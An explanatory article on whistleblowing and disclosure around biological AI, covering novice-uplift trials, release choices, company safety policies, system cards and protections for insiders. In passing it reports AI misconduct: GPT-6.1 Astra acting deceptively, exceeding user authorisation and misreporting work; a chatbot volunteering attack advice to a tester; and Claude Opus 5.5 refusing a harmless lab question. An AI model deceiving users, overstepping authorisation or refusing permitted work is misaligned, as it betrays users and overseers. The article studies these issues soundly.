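# Whistleblowing and disclosure in biological AI

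## What is biological AI, and what is there to disclose?

Biological AI is artificial intelligence that helps people understand, predict or design living things and the molecules inside them. Researchers use it to predict the shapes of proteins, look for drugs and vaccines, and plan and interpret experiments. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning the same ability can be used for good or to cause serious harm. The people who first notice a danger usually work inside the companies and laboratories that build these systems, or test the systems for them under contract. Whistleblowing and disclosure get their knowledge to somebody who can act on it. But a careless disclosure can also do damage, because it may give dangerous knowledge to someone who would misuse it. Telling the right people that a danger exists is therefore different from publishing the details that would let others exploit it.

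### Two kinds of system

A biological model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. In one harmless use, the protein model ESM3 generated a new green fluorescent protein, a glowing molecule that biologists use as a marker. The protein worked, although its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). These models typically take in sequences and return sequences or scores, and users need some training in biology to do anything useful with the models.

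A general-purpose model is a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, that can also answer questions about biology and plan biological work. A student with a failed experiment and an ambiguous image can ask such a model what probably went wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks roughly like this, in which a model has to interpret raw laboratory data.

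A general-purpose model might help more people carry out dangerous work that experts already know how to do, because it can explain how. A biological model might let experts design things they couldn't design before. Scientists have used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. But Chan and colleagues note that no published study has yet gone from AI design to laboratory proof of a new virus or microbe that makes people ill.

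The distinction between language models and biological models is becoming less clear. Developers now build agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan a job and operate other software, including biological tools. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reported early signs that language models could help people use specialised tools they could not otherwise handle. It also noted that the few published biosecurity studies had covered only language models, and that no outside body had published an assessment of a biological model. This matters for disclosure because, when nobody outside has tested a model, what its developers happen to have noticed may be all that anyone knows about it. Most of the evidence below is still about chatbots.

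### How much does a model help?

The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets the baseline at public tools alone, such as a search engine. By that standard, a chatbot that recites an alarming fact from a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. Early sceptics relied on this argument. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, replied in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting everything in one answer is very different from hunting for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Both arguments are reasonable, and deciding between them requires an experiment with a comparison group.

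The first such experiments found little effect. OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and saw at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. Both studies used models from 2023. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. This exam score doesn't show whether AI helps beginners do better in the lab.

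*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus is harmless and a standard research tool. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks.

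Four people in the model group managed it, or 5.2%, and five in the internet group, or 6.6%.

Nine successes in total are too few to support much of a conclusion either way, although the result looks like no uplift. The team had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With success so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

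Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI help, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the best guess, but the models may have made success somewhat less likely, or more than two and a half times as likely. The estimate deserves less trust than a planned one because the researchers thought of it after seeing the data. However, participants with models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, which also suggests a benefit.

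Models that beat virologists on written tests helped little in the lab. The usual explanation was that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for the work that comes only from doing it. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Later evidence supports him. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one of the central tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group asked for the right materials but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so the difficulty seemed to be in the physical work. From the notebooks, they found that only 29 people had used the right materials and the right approach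 in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at 41%. Much of the failure came in choosing the materials and approach, which a person does entirely on a computer.

This finding matters because a model's bad advice is easier to fix than a person's poor laboratory skills, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. But it does not prove that a newer model would produce uplift. The 29 may have been the more able participants, and no published trial has yet tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory.

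The newer trials all test work on paper or on screen, and their results don't agree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices computer-based biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure seems to be an odds ratio; accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. Gupta and colleagues, working at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had non-experts write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. In the most recent trial, reported in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus with either an unreleased model called Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can already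 download. The trial was small and its result is not statistically significant. It also measures only how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3, and that difference could be close to zero even if both models help a great deal.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already added precautions during 2025 because, as Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In effect, they have treated those models and later ones as past a first threshold in their own safety policies. This doesn't contradict the trial, in which Hong and colleagues tested whether help would show up in a comparison and found no clear sign of it. A company deciding on safeguards needs to know whether it can rule out serious help, and an interval that reaches 2.62, for models that are already out of date, rules out very little.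 Hong and colleagues also warn against reading their result as a worst case. Acting before there is proof seems right, since wrongly judging a model safe could kill a great many people, while the opposite mistake mostly costs money and frustrates biologists. But it means that people inside these companies are working with suspicion and partial evidence, which makes it harder to say when one of them should speak up.

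### Four kinds of disclosure

People use "disclosure" for several different acts. The four that matter here differ in who discloses, to whom, and about what.

| Kind | Who speaks | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | An employee, contractor or tester with inside knowledge | A person or body able to act, such as a board, a regulator or a legislator, and sometimes the press | A danger or wrongdoing, often one that the organisation would rather not discuss |
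| Capability disclosure | The developer | Governments, customers and the public | The dangerous things its own model can do |
| Coordinated disclosure | Whoever finds a weakness | First those who can fix it, and the public after the fix or a deadline | A gap in a safeguard |
| Misuse report | The company that provides the model | Authorities, other companies or the public | Users who tried to misuse it |

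A developer controls two of these. It decides what goes into the system card, the document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. It also decides which misuse cases to report, except where the law specifies them. Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker first and allows time to fix it. This assumes that someone can fix the flaw, which is not always true of an AI model. Whistleblowing is the remaining option for an insider who thinks the organisation has got one of the others wrong, for instance by leaving a test result out of the system card.

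None of the four requires anyone to publish scientific detail. If a test finds that a certain model helped beginners past a step that normally stops them, a regulator can begin to act on that finding, but a would-be attacker can't do much with it. A transcript of the help would be useful to both.

The transcript is an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. A recipe has to be correct to help an attacker, and a correct one works for anyone who has it and can't be recalled once it spreads. Pannu and colleagues make this point about the results a model produces. Once public, these results can serve as a blueprint for people who may live beyond the reach of DNA synthesis screening, the checks by which companies that make DNA to order try to catch dangerous sequences and suspect customers.

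The separation is imperfect, because an attacker who hears only that a model is dangerous still learns which model to try. A warning without details is also hard to check, which makes it easy for a company to dismiss or a crank to invent. The practical solution is usually to show the evidence privately to the few people who need it, and to tell everyone else only that it exists and what it implies.

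### Ways of releasing a model

How much time there is for any of this depends on how the developer releases the model.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. With a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it questions and receive answers. With managed access, the developer gives the model only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models through the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

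The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it after release and can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. These controls can also block legitimate requests. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test from September 2026 in which a researcher asked several models a harmless question about preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, and all the open-weight models in the comparison answered. The test used one question and one expert judge, so it provides little evidence about answer quality, but it shows a developer changing what its service will discuss from one version to the next.

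After an open release, users can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask or shut anyone out. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working. Users can also train the model further, which can undo the developer's precautions. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left certain viruses out of its model's training data for safety. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the open model on data from viruses of that kind. Evo 2's developers also excluded viruses that infect humans, and a later team got around the exclusion with additional training, though Chan and colleagues call the recovered ability modest.

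Open release is therefore the only one of the three that a developer can't take back. However, closing a hosted model doesn't erase what users have learned from it, and managed access stays reversible only as long as approved users don't receive a copy that could leak. Openness is normal for biological models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail, and of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The survey found no correlation between how open a tool was and how useful it might be for misuse, which suggests that danger hasn't guided these release decisions.

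### One finding, followed through

An invented case shows where each kind of disclosure would begin. Suppose a company hires a virologist, Ines, to test a general-purpose model a month before release. She describes to the model a problem that once held up her laboratory for weeks. It finds the cause at once, then warns her of a second problem she hadn't mentioned.

Ines has seen a sign of a dangerous capability, an ability of the model that could materially help someone cause mass harm. She hasn't measured uplift, because she knew what to ask and could tell that the answer was right. Many of the beginners in the trial could do neither. So she first writes up the session, marks it as sensitive and sends it to the company's safety team. This is the job the company hired her to do, and hardly anyone would call it whistleblowing.

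Suppose the team takes her seriously and confirms the problem in a proper test with novices. Capability disclosure begins when the company reports this in the system card or tells a government before release. The company can state how much the novices improved without publishing any of the exchange.

The company may also discover that its filter missed Ines's questions because of a flaw that other companies' filters share. Coordinated disclosure begins with privately telling those companies about the flaw and giving them a deadline for fixing it. A misuse report is possible only once the model has users. If an account starts asking the same questions as Ines and the rest of the conversation suggests that its owner wants to hurt people, the company has something to report to the police and perhaps to its competitors.

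Or the team might thank her but do nothing, leaving the release date unchanged and her session out of the draft system card. If Ines then bypasses the team and goes to the board or an outside regulator, she is whistleblowing.

Something close to the first part of this story has happened. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was testing a chatbot for its developer when it gave him unprompted advice about an attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the New York Times, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The company added safeguards, but Relman thought they were insufficient. SFist's article doesn't identify the chatbot or the pathogen. It does report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that such answers reflect public information and don't enable harm in the real world. This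 is a claim about uplift, and one expert's test can't settle it.

Ines's deadline depends on the kind of release. If the company plans a hosted service, a warning that arrives a month late can still lead to better filters, though users will have had access without them for that month. If it plans to publish the weights, her warning has to reach someone who can stop the release before the company uploads the files.

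## What pushes developers to release and insiders to keep quiet?

Whoever receives Ines's warning will probably have strong reasons to go ahead with the release, and these depend largely on where she works. A company that waits loses money and falls behind its rivals, while a university laboratory earns credit by publishing a model that other people can use. In either place, insiders like Ines have reasons to keep quiet, because they have careers to think about and are often bound by confidentiality agreements.

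### Companies

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on new models over safety concerns. A few days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were strong enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might release models on different timetables, just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that delays a model before selling shares risks a lower valuation as well as a few months' lost sales, because investors will value it partly on whether its newest model is ahead.

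Anthropic has explained in unusual detail how competition discourages developers from pausing. Earlier versions of its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, introduced in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a precaution works only if everybody takes it. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing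 ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation.

By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge in advance.

Withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But every company can use this reasoning to justify a release by pointing to the others. The reasoning also depends on knowing what competitors are about to release and how well they have protected it, which a company can usually only guess.

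The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely. They also report Anthropic's complaint that the pledge discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or a halt. Under version 3.0, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can admit in it that a risk is high without having to stop.

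Williams and Freund came to accept the new policy largely because of this transparency. They still think dropping the pledge makes releases with unacceptable risks more likely. A pause would have shown outsiders that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report that finds the risk too high and then justifies the release will have the same effect.

The rewrite left the existing safeguards for biology alone. Anthropic still promises, whatever its competitors do, to keep the filters, user checks and security measures meant to stop people with basic technical training from making known kinds of weapon. For models that could help expert teams create something far worse than COVID-19, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones and says it will share the most worrying threats with policymakers. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry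 at this level, under which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic won't commit to meeting that standard alone, so the gap between its promise and its recommendation gives some idea of how much it thinks competition reduces safety.

Version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a model, when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures. Both apply to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic currently judges capability by how much a model speeds up AI research. Danger in biology alone would not trigger either promise. Anthropic has revised the policy three times since, most recently with version 3.3 in May 2026.

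Competition doesn't always lead developers to release a model. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. It also sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Neither outlet gave biology as a reason.

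The decision shows that a leading developer will give up a major release even with rivals close behind. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a biological danger. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so releasing it would have hurt OpenAI's customers too. A model that helps one user in ten million make a weapon still works well for everyone else, and most of the people it endangers are not customers. OpenAI also had an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, so it still had a product to sell.

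### Academic groups

Most university groups have no product to protect. Their members' careers depend on publications and citations, and a model that anyone can download tends to attract more of both. Journals usually want enough code for other scientists to check a result, as do many funders. These rules exist to prevent untestable claims, but they also push developers to release models openly, whether or not the models are dangerous.

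The dispute over AlphaFold 3 shows how hard scientists will push even a company to release its code. AlphaFold 3 is an AI model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, and scientists could use the model only through a website, with a limit of ten predictions a day. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, one of the paper's reviewers, had repeatedly asked for the code and never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

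Dunbrack and nine colleagues protested in an open letter. The AlphaFold 3 paper came with pseudocode, an outline of how the program works. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues estimated in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that turning it into a working program would take months. They also complained that nobody could check one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims, about new drug-like molecules, because the website didn't allow such predictions.

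After the letter had gathered more than 500 signatures, the model's developers promised on X to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* objected that a post on X was not binding. The developers kept their word, and Isomorphic Labs announced the release on 11 November 2024. Anyone could now download the code for non-commercial use, but the weights were available only on request to scientists with an academic affiliation, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a repost of a *Nature* news story.

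Biosecurity played little part in this argument. Google DeepMind said it was offering only a website in order to balance research access against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic Labs uses the model to look for drugs. The protest letter doesn't mention biosecurity. The company did write a separate statement, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024). *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity, among many other factors, when it decides about code, but she didn't say whether it had affected this decision.

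The final terms for AlphaFold 3 resemble managed access, but they protect a drug business better than they protect the public. Applicants mainly have to be doing non-commercial work at a recognised institution, a condition that a malicious academic could meet. Withholding the code would not have worked for long. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi and his group had already begun to rebuild the model from the published pseudocode. If a model really were dangerous, its developers would need to hold back some details before publishing the paper.

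Only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one widely quoted survey (about 11 tools) had any safeguards. Many biological models have no obvious harmful use and don't need safeguards, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The survey of 57 leading tools that Chan and colleagues cite is more informative, because its researchers also judged how dangerous each tool might be. They put 13 tools (23%) in the highest category for potential misuse, and eight of those were fully open source.

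A list of eight is short enough for somebody to examine each entry properly, but the field is growing too quickly for any such list to stay complete. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* described a database of more than 360 biological models that they had compiled at Epoch AI, a research institute. A later edition, described in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, contains 1,196.

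Some academics have tried to change the habit. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, have signed voluntary commitments to check their systems for safety and security problems before release. Two of the paper's authors signed. But a signatory whose checks find something alarming still has a paper to publish, and will get much less credit for a model that isn't released.

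### The case for open release

Open release has helped biology a great deal. Wankowicz and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of the disputed model. Anyone could download AlphaFold 2's code, and other scientists extended it to design new proteins and to predict how several proteins assemble. They could not have done either through a website with a daily limit.

Openness also lets outsiders find out how a model behaves. AlQuraishi told GEN that researchers trained OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, on proteins with one common kind of internal structure and found that it could still predict the rough shape of another kind. They had to retrain the model to learn this. Someone looking for hidden dangers may need the same freedom, and developers may be slow to grant it to their critics.

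Defence is another reason to release models. Scientists who develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and better DNA synthesis screening need capable models, and they far outnumber would-be attackers. Safeguards get in these scientists' way. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites interviews suggesting that the protections on commercial AI agents often block legitimate biological work.

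Poorer laboratories have another reason to want open models, because they can't afford to train their own. Wankowicz and colleagues warn that training is becoming too expensive for academic institutions in general, and people at universities in Ghana, Iran and Brazil signed their letter. But a laboratory without suitable computers can't run a downloaded model, so a free website may serve it better.

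Most of these benefits depend on broad access, and managed access could provide a good part of them. It would be least helpful to scientists whose institutions the developer doesn't recognise and critics the developer would rather not approve. Somebody also has to run the checks every year, which would be hard for a small university group whose grant has ended. These drawbacks are acceptable for a handful of dangerous models but hard to justify for hundreds of harmless ones. Pannu and colleagues likewise want narrow restrictions, aimed at abilities that could help start a pandemic. Open release then remains the norm, but somebody has to test a model before its weights go online, and this approach depends on that person's judgement.

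### When one mistake is enough

Suppose 20 groups could each release the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all 20 judge it correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one group releases it is about 64%.

Each group in this example is careful enough to be right 19 times out of 20, but the model probably gets released anyway. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can settle the outcome by acting alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides. To bring the overall chance of release back down to 5%, each of the 20 groups would have to cut its error rate to about 0.26%, or one mistake in roughly 390 decisions.

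The 64% figure assumes that the groups err independently, but real groups read the same papers, train on the same public data and use many of the same tests. If all 20 always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be 5%. If half of each group's 5% came from a blind spot that all of them share, and the rest from separate errors, the chance that somebody releases the model would be about 42%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but when the blind spot is to blame, all 20 groups are wrong at once and none of them will warn the others.

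Groups also differ in how careful they are. If 19 of them keep their 5% error rate and the last is wrong half the time, the chance that at least one errs rises to 81%. Groups influence each other too. A group that knew 19 others had looked at the same model and held back would have good reason to doubt its own judgement, but laboratories rarely announce what they have decided not to release. Releases are public, so everyone else can use the excuse that a rival has already done it.

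Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the group as a whole would decide, for example by voting or deferring to a shared authority. The advice matters more for open weights than for a hosted model. The calculation also assumes that the model is dangerous. If it is harmless, making everyone wait for the most cautious group only delays useful science.

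### Individuals

An employee who thinks her company is about to make this mistake may have signed away the right to say so. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI felt pressure to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep shares they had already earned. Someone with most of her savings in those shares could have lost them by warning the public. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms and what followed.

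In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal acts, and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks.

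OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms that year. Wilson and colleagues credit the letter, but the press had exposed the terms a few weeks earlier, so the letter can't have been the only cause. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. They alleged that the company also required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint was still unresolved when Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025. OpenAI had said that it didn't prohibit disclosures to law enforcement, but they point out that this is not clearly a promise not to punish people who make them.

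Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further on paper. The company says it won't impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and that staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promises to show its full Risk Reports to most staff, so that many people could notice if the public version left out something important. But permission to criticise a company doesn't necessarily include permission to reveal confidential information. If an employee can say that a model worries her but can't describe the test that worried her, her warning is easy to dismiss.

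Contracts matter less to people who expect to suffer for reporting anyway. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who expected the use of official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would breach a confidentiality agreement. These quotations were selected from an anonymous survey and appear in a document that argues for a new law, so they show that such fears exist but not how common they are.

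Few companies build the most advanced models, and an employee who gets a reputation for disloyalty at one may struggle to find work at the others. Foreign staff can also lose the right to stay in the country. A worker on an American H-1B visa normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An academic who depends on a supervisor for a visa and a reference is in a similar position, and has no safety team to go to. Nobody seems to have measured how often these risks keep people in AI quiet, but they probably have some effect.

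Small changes in each employee's willingness to report can make a large difference to whether a warning gets out. Suppose ten employees have seen the same dangerous result and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it outside the company. The chance that at least one reports it is about 65%. If the contract they have all signed cuts each person's chance to 2%, that falls to about 18%. Independence is doubtful here too, because the ten work together, and one respected colleague who calls the test unreliable may dissuade the other nine from reporting.

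That colleague may well be right, since the trials with novices leave plenty of room for honest doubt. Someone like Ines knows that a false alarm could damage her credibility and delay a useful product, and she can easily assume that the safety team has seen better evidence than she has. Even if she isn't sure, she can report what she saw and ask somebody to test it.

People who take the danger seriously have another reason to keep quiet, because speaking up might spread it. If Ines posted her transcript online to prove her point, she would be acting unilaterally, and the unilateralist's curse would apply to her too. If ten colleagues had the same transcript, only one would have to misjudge the risk for it to become public. The same fear is a much weaker reason to keep the transcript from a board member or a regulator, who can compare her judgement with other people's before anyone acts.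 If nobody else has noticed the problem and she says nothing, the company will release the model with the dangerous ability still in it.

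## What do developers have to say about dangerous biological capabilities?

If the safety team accepts Ines's finding, how much outsiders learn depends on what her employer chooses to publish and what the law requires. Developers of the leading general-purpose models publish long accounts of their biological tests. Developers of biological models publish much less, and the new laws on advanced AI mostly don't cover them.

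### Inside a system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) states its biological finding in one sentence. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones.

Each label has a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. In the CB-1 model, an individual or small group gets hold of a known weapon. In the CB-2 model, a better-resourced team creates something far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic calls this scenario inherently uncertain in its February *Risk Report* (2026).

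A CB-1 finding no longer changes much, because Anthropic already applies its stricter biological safeguards to its best models. The argument is about CB-2, which Anthropic assessed by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Its testers found that the two models differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

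The tests of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, illustrate these weaknesses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the November 2026 system card. Each participant used the model on a research task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 on the rare earths task. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

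But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also kept citing barely relevant research and overestimated how new its own small variations were. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas and details mattered.

The time savings are weaker evidence than they look, since they come from participants' opinions and graders' estimates of how the work would have gone without the model. The feasibility scores are more informative about CB-2, because saving three weeks on a plan that won't work doesn't give a team a weapon. Still, the estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, and readers can't tell from the published results how high the feasibility scores would have to rise before Anthropic changed its answer.

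Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks for that number. He worries that each model will look like a small step up from the last, and that this method won't catch the one that crosses the threshold. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human labour. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Human trials are probably better evidence, but they are slow, and Anthropic now releases a major model every few weeks.

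The threshold has also moved. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Since version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon to meet the threshold. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, but the contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold".

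The difference matters because a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing the world's best specialist. In June 2026, soon after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Under the old wording, that comes close to saying the model meets the threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, and Anthropic did publish both the change and its concerns about the model. But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it just as its models get close to it.

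### Safeguards, redactions and outside checks

Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen conversations as they happen. According to the February Risk Report, Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers.

A published safeguard can still be hard to judge. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters, and Fable's block most biology research. When they block a request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says the protection is as strong as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both can be true if the old filters were blocking a lot of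 harmless work. To check this, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests each version lets through, which the number of blocks doesn't show.

Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that described every weakness in its filters would help people get past them. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix from the February Risk Report. The August report has a section on what the company redacts, so readers at least know that something is missing.

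Outside evaluators checked less of the biological finding than readers might assume. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two, Frontier Design and METR, but METR's agreement covered only whether the model speeds up AI research. METR (2026) had access for ten business days, used five tasks and took no payment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic may have corrected only errors, but the arrangement let it influence how METR worded the result. For Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model before release.

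*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that became public only because Anthropic reported it. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its biological classifiers had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict. The February report listed safeguards, but nobody reading it could have discovered the gap from outside. Anthropic deserves credit for its candour in August. The episode also shows how much a public safety report depends on the company knowing what its own systems are doing, and on staff being willing to report problems they notice.

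Developers also describe risks to investors. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) quotes a warning in the filing that the company's best models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people who want such weapons. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the filing itself is a better source, but the wording fits what Anthropic has published elsewhere. Companies can be sued for hiding risks from investors, which pushes them to disclose but also leads their lawyers to list every conceivable risk, and such lists rarely help anyone decide which danger is urgent.

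### What the makers of biological models publish

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3, which are among the largest biological models, took precautions. Evo 2's developers excluded pathogens of humans and other complex organisms from its training data. A Stanford group led by Tina Hernandez-Boussard helped Arc Institute, the non-profit research organisation behind the model, with responsible development, according to AIwire's *Cracking Biology's Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025). Arc then published the weights, code and data. Biohub's *ESM3* mentions a framework for responsible development that the model's developers wrote. They also removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data of the small version they released openly.

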